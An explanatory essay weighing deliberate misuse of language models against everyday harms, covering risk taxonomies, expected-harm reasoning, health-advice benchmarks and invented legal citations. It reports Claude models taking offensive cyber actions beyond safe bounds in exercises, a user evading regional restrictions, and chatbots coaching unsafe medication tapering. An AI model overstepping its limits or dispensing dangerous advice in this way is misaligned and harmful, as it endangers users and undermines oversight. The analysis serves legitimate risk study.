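# Weighing Deliberate Misuse of Language Models against Everyday Harms

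## The two kinds of harm and a common scale for them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can harm people in two broad ways. Someone can deliberately use a model to do damage, from running a scam to building a biological weapon. Or someone with no ill intent can ask an ordinary question, get a bad answer and be harmed by acting on it. Companies, regulators and researchers have limited staff and money, so they have to divide their effort between the two. Deciding how to divide it is hard because lawsuits, hospital reports and user studies document harm from ordinary use, while the evidence on the worst deliberate attacks is mostly laboratory tests and expert judgement.

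Bowen Wan, a woman in Seattle with severe epilepsy, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), the chatbot helped her cut her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the taper was unsafe and could trigger seizures. She died in 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents have sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that the chatbot designed the tapering schedule and in effect practised medicine without a licence. As Helena Ward notes in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), no court has yet tested the claim that the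 taper contributed to her death.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the US who used the company's Claude models over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher disguised their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Automatic filters kept the work off the company's stronger models, and Anthropic estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic reports no injuries and does not claim that the scientists in its case studies intended harm.

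Suppose one case is a death whose cause is disputed, and another is a small amount of help to a project that might, if things went very badly, contribute to a pandemic. Deciding which deserves more attention requires at least four things: how often such cases happen, how bad the outcomes are, how much difference the model made, and a unit for expressing the result.

### Sorting harms by intent

Misuse is the use of a model by a person who intends harm. Everyday harm, which some writers call mundane harm, comes from ordinary use with no ill intent. The definitions depend on intent rather than severity, so the damage from either can be minor or fatal.

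Everyday use can also cause unusual harms short of death. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a 60-year-old who changed his diet after consulting ChatGPT and took sodium bromide he had bought online. Three months later he was in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a simpler error. Investigators asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely combine Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT answered that the two do not interact, a mistake any prescriber would recognise as dangerous.

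Intent is easy to include in a definition but hard to observe. Much of biology is dual use, so the same work can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Another of Anthropic's cases concerned a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that would have altered its ability to spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes a speaker on the case as saying, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Even the researchers may not know whether their work is meant for a weapon. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

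The bird flu case counts as misuse only provisionally, because any count of misuse cases depends partly on guesses about motive. If the researcher meant well and the virus escaped through a laboratory accident, the result could be a catastrophe without any misuse.

### Two taxonomies

Researchers at Google DeepMind also sort risks partly by who has bad intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

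- **Misuse:** the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

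Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different defences, and they warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps. Everyday harm falls mostly under mistakes, but Wan's case fits poorly there because months of conversation are hardly a short sequence of outputs. Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that a model picked up in training. If training had left ChatGPT with a habit of reassuring people, her case might count as misalignment.

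The paper names mistakes as a risk area but then sets them aside. Shah and colleagues argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when no adversary is involved, and that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They define severe harm as harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, and they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A fatal self-driving car crash, for example, does not count because human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. By the same rule, deaths from bad medical answers would never count as severe, however many there were, as long as they kept happening at a regular rate.

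That is a decision about scope, not a finding that everyday harms are small. The paper says that other risks matter too, and for most of them it recommends "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching what goes wrong, and fixing it. It reserves precaution, which means acting before there is clear evidence, for harms too serious to let happen before acting.

The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by MIT researchers, covers a wider range of risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built the first version from 43 existing classifications of AI risk (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). By December 2025 it was in its fourth version and had more than 1,700 entries (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The table below uses the 7 domains and 24 subdomains from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, with some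 names shortened. The last column is an interpretation, since the MIT team does not sort its entries into misuse and everyday harm.

| Domain | Subdomains | Where the two kinds of harm fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 exposure to toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups | Mostly everyday harm |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security vulnerabilities and attacks | Both: a leak can be an accident, an attack needs an attacker |
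| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem | Mostly everyday harm, including wrong medical answers |
| 4. Malicious actors | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence; 4.2 fraud, scams and manipulation; 4.3 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse, with the catastrophic kind mainly in 4.3 |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency | Everyday harm |
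| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental | 6.1 centralised power; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devalued human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm | Mostly neither; close to DeepMind's structural risks |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks | Mixed: 7.3 is often everyday harm, 7.2 can enable misuse, 7.1 is misalignment |

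Wan's death could go under subdomain 3.1, 5.1 or 7.3, depending on whether the person classifying it blames the false information, her reliance on it, or the model's lack of skill. This makes totals by subdomain less reliable than they look.

Slattery and colleagues also classified the risks in the repository by intent. In the 2024 version, they coded 35% as intentional, 37% as unintentional and the rest as unclear. Their "intentional" category can include an AI system pursuing a goal as well as deliberate misuse by people, so this split doesn't match the one between misuse and everyday harm.

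Their coverage figures are more informative, at least about what authors choose to write about. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 54% of the source documents, false or misleading information in 39%, and overreliance in 24%. Reports of actual events look different. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists 253 incidents under lack of capability or robustness, 193 under fraud and scams, and 105 under false or misleading information. (It uses the repository's older numbering, in which fraud is 4.3 and weapons 4.2, so categories should be matched by name.) Neither count measures damage, and a single incident can be anything from an embarrassing answer to a death.

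### Cases near the line

It makes more sense to confine misuse to harm that someone intends for other people, and to count it as everyday harm when a user in crisis asks a chatbot about methods of suicide and it discusses them. Read literally, the second case is also misuse, since the user intends harm and the developer does not want the model to assist. But the user is also the victim, and treating them as an adversary leads to the wrong remedy, because they need a better response and banning their account would not provide one. Legal complaints also support counting this as everyday harm. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a parent's claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent their child's suicide, so the complaint is about what the chatbot failed to do.

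A chatbot's recommendation of a scam shop is harder to classify because a criminal is involved. It is everyday harm to the shopper, who had an ordinary purpose and got a bad answer, and the criminal may never have used the model. If the criminal also used a model to write the shop's pages, there is misuse as well, and the same lost money can appear in two sets of statistics. Someone adding up harms has to count the loss in only one category. It makes sense to count it as everyday harm if the aim is to improve recommendations, and as misuse if the aim is to catch fraud.

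An autonomous agent that breaks into a computer system unasked fits neither kind of harm, because no person intended the damage and no ordinary user acted on a wrong answer. Anthropic has assessed incidents in which Claude models, working on cybersecurity exercises, took offensive actions that risked harm in the real world. When the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took such actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop.

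Misalignment is also worth treating separately because efforts to reduce it can make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want may also do so for people who intend harm.

Misuse varies widely. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell mention targeted phishing emails, fake pornographic images, and a drug-discovery model that researchers used to find more than 40,000 potential toxins. The cases in Anthropic's report range from a network of fake dating apps to missile guidance software. Catastrophic misuse means attacks that could kill very many people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Common misuse is mostly fraud and other crime that does limited damage to each victim.

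For measurement purposes, common misuse is more like bad medical advice than a biological attack. Both common misuse and bad medical advice have many separate victims, produce steady reports, and let researchers see whether a countermeasure works. Common and catastrophic misuse also call for different countermeasures. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish between restricting what a model can do, limiting the damage once someone misuses it (by taking down a fake image, for example), and punishing offenders or compensating victims afterwards. Because restrictions also block legitimate users, Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later steps where those suffice. They think restrictions are most clearly warranted when the potential harm is especially large, when the later steps work poorly, or when developers can target the restriction narrowly. A pandemic meets the first two conditions much more easily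 than a phishing email does.

### Expected harm

The usual way to put unlike risks on one scale is expected harm. List the possible outcomes, multiply each outcome's probability by its size, and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + … + pₙ × hₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome over some period and h is the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad advice leads to 1,000 deaths a year, each in a separate event (the steady risk), and that there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills one million people (the rare risk). Both risks have an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, which for the rare risk is 0.001 × 1,000,000.

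The two risks kill the same number of people per year on average, but the rare risk's toll varies far more. If the fatal events occur independently, the steady risk's yearly toll has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 32 deaths, compared with about 31,600 for the rare risk. Over ten years, the steady risk kills around 10,000 people, while the rare risk has a 99% chance of killing nobody.

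The steady risk is much easier to measure from experience than the rare one. One year of good records would measure the steady risk to within roughly 6%, and if a new warning halved the deaths, the drop would be obvious the next year. Suppose one expert puts the rare risk at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%, so their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of ten. Ten years without an event should hardly change either expert's mind, because that outcome has a 99% chance on the lower estimate and a 90% chance on the higher one. Experience will not settle the disagreement in time to be useful, so the estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, such as tests of what people can do with a model.

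The two harms also differ in reversibility. Each death from bad advice is final for the person who dies, but society can change course after the first hundred. A million deaths at once would allow no such correction, and would probably lead to further losses, through overwhelmed hospitals and broken supply chains, that a count of direct deaths leaves out. The formula can't settle whether this justifies spending more to remove the rare risk. Someone might reasonably think it does, while someone else might reasonably reply that every life counts equally and that we know the steady risk exists.

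### Choices that change the answer

Much of the disagreement about priorities comes from choices that people make before they start calculating, such as which unit to use. The man with bromide poisoning adds nothing to a count of deaths, and neither does nearly all fraud, though fraud is a large harm when measured in money. A billion dollars of losses equals 100 deaths for someone who values a life at 10 million dollars, and 500 for someone who values it at 2 million. Healthy life years measure time lost to early death or illness. In that unit, the man's hospital stay is a small loss, and the death of a young adult counts several times as much as a death at 80.

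The time horizon can matter even more. In the invented example, if the yearly chance of the attack rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, reaching 1% in the tenth, the two risks are still equal in the first year. Over the decade, however, the expected toll is 55,000 deaths for the rare risk and 10,000 for the steady one. The steady risk may also change, rising as more people use chatbots or falling as the answers improve.

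Gross risk is all the harm in which a model played some part. Marginal risk is only the harm that the model adds to the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without it, for instance with a search engine or no help at all. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 people who die after bad chatbot advice would have died anyway, following equally bad advice from a web forum. The marginal toll is then 300. If good chatbot advice also saves 400 people whom the forum would have failed, the net toll is minus 100, meaning that chatbots save lives overall. Suppose too that the yearly chance of the attack would be 0.08% without models. The marginal toll of the rare risk is then 200. Which of the two risks is larger therefore depends on whether one counts the people whom good advice saved.

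Both opening cases require this subtraction. In Wan's case, it depends on whether she would have cut her dose anyway or asked a neurologist. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution and probably had physical access to virus samples, so most of the danger in that project would exist without Claude. Anthropic defines uplift by the same comparison, as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Elsewhere the word more often means how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had. Uplift in that sense is only one part of marginal risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and what else would stop them.

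Finally, the estimate depends on which models it covers. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give that assurance for its current ones. A measurement of biological risk can therefore go out of date within about a year. People who disagree about priorities are often talking about different systems. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across most non-physical work, while a court hearing the Wan case will look at a product she was using in 2025.

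People who have to set priorities tend to take one of three positions. Some put catastrophic misuse first, because nobody can learn to prevent a pandemic by trial and error. Anderljung and Hazell lean this way when they write that some risks will probably be too great to ignore, even if addressing them hinders legitimate use. Others put present harms first, because people are suffering them now and researchers can check whether a remedy works. A third view is that the two rarely compete, since they mostly call for different specialists and tools, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also fund work on both.

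## Measuring harm from incorrect health advice

Researchers have measured harm from incorrect health advice better than any other everyday harm, but each of the main studies covers only one or two of the steps that lead to it. A person has to ask a question, receive an unsafe answer, act on it, and suffer harm that they would otherwise have avoided. The studies also differ in their models, their patients and what they count as unsafe.

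### How many people ask

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and about one in four of its 800 million regular users does so each week. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) gives a slightly higher weekly figure, more than 230 million, which also covers questions about wellness. All these figures come from OpenAI's analysis of its message logs and exclude other chatbots.

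Many of the health questions people put to ChatGPT carry little risk of harm, such as how to compare insurance plans or dispute a bill. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed real conversations for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) and found that the largest group of health questions were requests for general information. Roughly a third were about symptoms or managing a condition. If that share holds elsewhere, perhaps 10 to 15 million people ask ChatGPT a clinical question each day.

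Surveys give a rough check on how many people in the United States use AI for health advice. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that 32% of respondents to a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, had turned to AI for health advice, including 16% who had asked about mental health. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five US adults had used AI for their health or healthcare in the previous three months, but that wording is broader because it includes bills and insurance claims.

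### How often the answer is unsafe

The most detailed test of medical answers is NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine). For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised July 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues picked 100 cases across ten specialties from written consultations at Stanford, in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice about a patient. They changed details to protect the patients, then compiled 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug.

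Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means it should not. A model can therefore err by recommending something harmful or by omitting something the patient needed. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it reasonable to go ahead cautiously, with extra medication and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

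They tested 20 language models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature before they answer. The table groups the rates that Klaus and MacCarthy list from the paper by developer.

| Developer or type | Share of cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Clinical tools | 2.9% (AMBOSS LiSA), 4.8% (Doximity Ask), 5.1% (OpenEvidence), 5.4% (Glass Health) |
| OpenAI | 8.9% (GPT-5.5), 9.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 9.8% (GPT-5.4) |
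| Google | 12.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 14.4% (MedGemma 27B), 15.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 21.4% (MedGemma 1.5 4B) |
| Anthropic | 13.6% (Claude Fable 5), 14.8% (Opus 4.7), 15.3% (Sonnet 5), 15.4% (Opus 4.8), 16.6% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Chinese developers | 14.8% (Qwen3.5 397B), 15.3% (Kimi K2.5), 15.4% (Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek R1), 16.4% (GLM 5.1), 19.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| xAI | 20.9% (Grok 4.3) |
| Meta | 24.6% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

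Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. Each case also came in ten altered versions, but a model that fails one version tends to fail the others, so the test is only as precise as one with 110 to 190 independent cases. At a 15% rate, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points in either direction. GPT-5.5 is clearly safer than Llama 4 Maverick on these cases, but the difference between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2.5 could easily be noise.

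Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but some of them are less alarming than the label "severe" suggests. A language model, rather than a physician, compared each answer with the list of rated actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but Wu and colleagues describe it as very strict, and it often scored an omission when an answer implied an action without spelling it out. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might have handled anyway.

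NOHARM uses doctors' questions about cases hard enough to send to a specialist. To find out what happens when members of the public ask, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories. The histories ran from December 2022 to February 2026 and contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers for safety from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. A score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

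By that standard, 20.6% of the health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. The rate was 8–12% for general health information, but 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about managing a condition. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been near someone with the disease.

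Scoring a conversation by its worst answer makes long conversations look riskier. If each answer had a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with five answers would have a 23% chance of a high-risk rating. This may partly explain why the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations, refuse less often, or put being helpful ahead of sending people to a doctor. Their data can't separate these explanations.

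They also rescored some of the conversations after giving Gemini a profile of the user based on what that person had told ChatGPT earlier. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights is fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. With the profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe turned out to be high-risk for that user. The rise was largest for fitness advice, at 26 to 30 points. The rescoring covered only 5,657 conversations from 427 users, and these were already riskier than average, so the overall figure of one in five would not necessarily rise by the same amount.

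No clinician scored the answers. To check the scores, one of the two authors read the 128 high-risk conversations in a sample of 400 and found a specific fault in every one. In 61 the advice was wrong or harmful, and in 56 ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the danger. This check gives the scores only limited support, because a reader who knows that an answer scored badly will usually find something wrong with it. It also couldn't reveal dangerous answers that Gemini had rated safe. The users were paid crowdworkers, mostly young and male in India and Pakistan, so the rates don't describe whole countries.

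Other tests have produced rates from about 5% to 50%, and the choice of questions probably accounts for much of that range. The highest rate comes from an audit in BMJ Open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers put 50 prompts to each of five chatbots in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that the answers could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers acknowledge that they may have inflated the result by choosing topics full of misinformation and using leading questions to strain the chatbots, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

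*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a low estimate from Draelos and colleagues, who found unsafe responses to 5–13% of 222 patient questions, depending on the model. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. A study led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, found an intermediate rate. Nordqvist reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (2026) that 20 models given prepared clinical instructions made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time. Brief safety reminders cut that to 10.1%, which suggests that some of these errors are easy to prevent.

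A chatbot's answer can also mislead through its sources. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links the chatbots supplied, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The share ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to 0.8% for Grok. The researchers did not measure how many people followed a link or bought anything.

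Most of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced. In October 2026, Illingworth put a version of the bromide patient's question to four chatbots for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (2026). None repeated the mistake, and their main weakness was leaving out information. The health technology company Cortico ran a larger test of recent models, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 points on 900 synthetic cases and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8, a difference too small to show which is better. The small, older Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a rule that treats every patient as urgent. Cortico uses its own point scale, so these scores can't be compared with NOHARM's percentages.

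### What people do with the answer

People don't always follow a chatbot's advice, so the accuracy of an answer may not determine whether it helps or harms them. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read a scenario written by doctors, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They then listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

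When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

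In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

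Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now very old. A newer model might produce better questions and fewer distracting possibilities, which would fix part of the problem. It might also score higher when tested without users and still leave its users no better off. Testing a model on simulated patients is a poor substitute for repeating the trial, since the simulated patients in this study did much better than the real participants, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios the participants would find difficult. The participants also were not in pain or afraid, and the scenarios covered common conditions, so people with a real or rarer illness might behave differently.

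Surveys measure reliance more directly, though they depend on people knowing why they did something. Klaus and MacCarthy report that 14% of those surveyed in a West Health-Gallup survey said AI health advice in the previous 30 days had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. If the question went only to people who had used AI for health, the share of all adults would be much smaller. Skipping a visit is also not always harmful. Someone who stays home with a cold saves time and money, while someone who stays home with chest pain may die, and both would give the same answer to the survey.

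### Why an unsafe answer is not yet an injury

The number of injuries that follow from unsafe advice depends on four quantities:

injuries = conversations × share unsafe × share acted on × share of those actions that injure

At the rate found in the donated histories, 200 of 1,000 health conversations would contain unsafe advice. None of the studies above measured how often users act on such advice or how often doing so causes an injury, so the rates used here are invented. If users act on 10% of the unsafe advice and 1% of those actions cause an injury, the result is 0.2 injuries. If the rates are 30% and 5%, the result is 3 injuries, or 15 times as many. Estimating deaths per year requires still more assumptions.

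Multiplying the two largest published numbers, forty million people a day and 24.6%, skips the middle of the chain. The result would be almost ten million severe harms a day, which hospitals would almost certainly notice. Klaus and MacCarthy don't do this calculation, but they argue that the NOHARM rates are even more alarming when applied to the public, since lay users usually lack the expertise to interpret the answers. A doctor is indeed more likely to catch a dangerous recommendation, but many people ask chatbots much easier questions than a doctor asks a specialist. The rate for the public could therefore be higher or lower, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the frequency of real clinical events.

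A large share of the errors are omissions, which do not always cause harm. If a chatbot leaves out a blood test, the patient may still get one from a doctor. The omission becomes dangerous when the patient has no other adviser, or when the answer sounds so complete that the patient sees no reason to ask anyone else. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about physicians, who trust a system more when it is usually accurate and so more easily miss the occasional bad answer.

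The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death, which her parents filed on 27 October 2026, alleges every step from question to injury. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes Wan as a 31-year-old software engineer who had started using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it that she saw it as a friend. According to Dupré, citing The New York Times, Wan asked ChatGPT whether they could cut her pills without telling her doctor. It reportedly replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that," and called this a common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard.

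If the quoted messages are accurate, they are strong evidence of unsafe advice, but whether that advice caused Wan's death is a separate question. She had been having near-daily seizures since around 2021, before she used ChatGPT, so a court would have to separate the danger of her illness from the danger added by the lower dose.

The injury is clearer in the bromide case. Illingworth reports that the patient's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and that he spent three weeks in hospital. But he had studied nutrition and decided to experiment on himself, so ChatGPT was only part of the cause. Cases like these show that injuries can happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed or how many people got the same advice and ignored it. After a drug is approved, companies and doctors report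 injuries to regulators. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that chatbot health advice needs comparable monitoring, and they suggest starting with donated chat histories.

### Benefits and the alternative to a chatbot

Good advice also has to reach someone, change what they do and leave them better off than they would have been without it. The best experimental evidence of benefit here comes from a trial with doctors that Wu and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark. They asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for six NOHARM cases each. For two cases the physicians could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The scoring rewarded appropriate actions and penalised harmful ones, weighting severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones.

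Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI. The gains were modest, partly because many of them barely used it. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. They still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had adopted every suggestion, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, since the doctors and the model tended to make different mistakes.

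The trial measured written plans rather than patients' health, and its scoring rewards completeness, which favors a model that produces long checklists. It is still good evidence that AI can improve a doctor's decisions on difficult cases. The result doesn't automatically extend to the public, because doctors know which details to mention and which suggestions to reject, and Bean and colleagues' participants struggled with both. The trials also used models from about two years apart, so some of the difference in results may come from the models rather than the users.

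Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. GPT-5.5's rate was about three quarters lower, and even Llama 4 Maverick's was a third lower. But these patients already had a doctor who was asking a specialist for help, so doing nothing wasn't their likely alternative. Doing nothing is a more realistic baseline for someone who can't reach or afford a doctor.

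Many people use ChatGPT for health questions when care is hard to reach. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. In late 2025, US users who lived more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital sent more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week. These figures don't measure whether the answers helped.

OpenAI also describes individual cases, including that of Ayrin Santoso in San Francisco, who asked ChatGPT about her mother's sudden vision loss in Indonesia. Her family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned that it could be a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure and went to hospital, and she has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. OpenAI picked this story to promote its product, just as lawyers choose the facts in a complaint to win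 a case. The story should be treated like Wan's death, as a plausible example of what can happen. It doesn't show how often such cases occur, and we can't be certain what the family would have done without ChatGPT.

The safest systems in NOHARM are clinical tools, which Klaus and MacCarthy say are available only to doctors and the medical community. They see these tools as proof that developers know how to make health advice safer. That may be too optimistic, since the tools did well on questions written by doctors and could also fail when a patient leaves out the crucial symptom. The harm from a missing referral and the benefit of a correct warning to go to hospital are both greatest where clinicians are hard to reach.

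## Measuring everyday harms in law, money and emotional reliance

Outside medicine, too, most studies cover only part of the path from a bad answer to harm. Courts document what happens when people rely on invented legal citations, but nobody knows how many filings contain them. Shopping and news tests measure how often chatbots give bad answers, but not what people do as a result. In cases of suicide and emotional dependence, the harm can be extreme and there may be a full record of the conversation, but it is very hard to tell what difference the chatbot made.

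### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations, and both lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them to judges. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of these incidents in 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that, with some exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Each entry is therefore good evidence that a false answer reached a courtroom. The total is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because it leaves out every fake citation that no judge noticed.

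The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubted that better detection explained the rise, since better detection should also have turned up many more cases from earlier years. The quarterly count began to fall in 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

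That fall may shrink as late entries arrive. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, 1,492 of them American. The database gained another 150 over the next six weeks, but Robert reports only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters. Fake citations may also be being replaced by errors that are harder to catch, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

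The penalties vary a lot:

- A federal judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a case against the offending side, and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
- A federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
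- In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000 (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).
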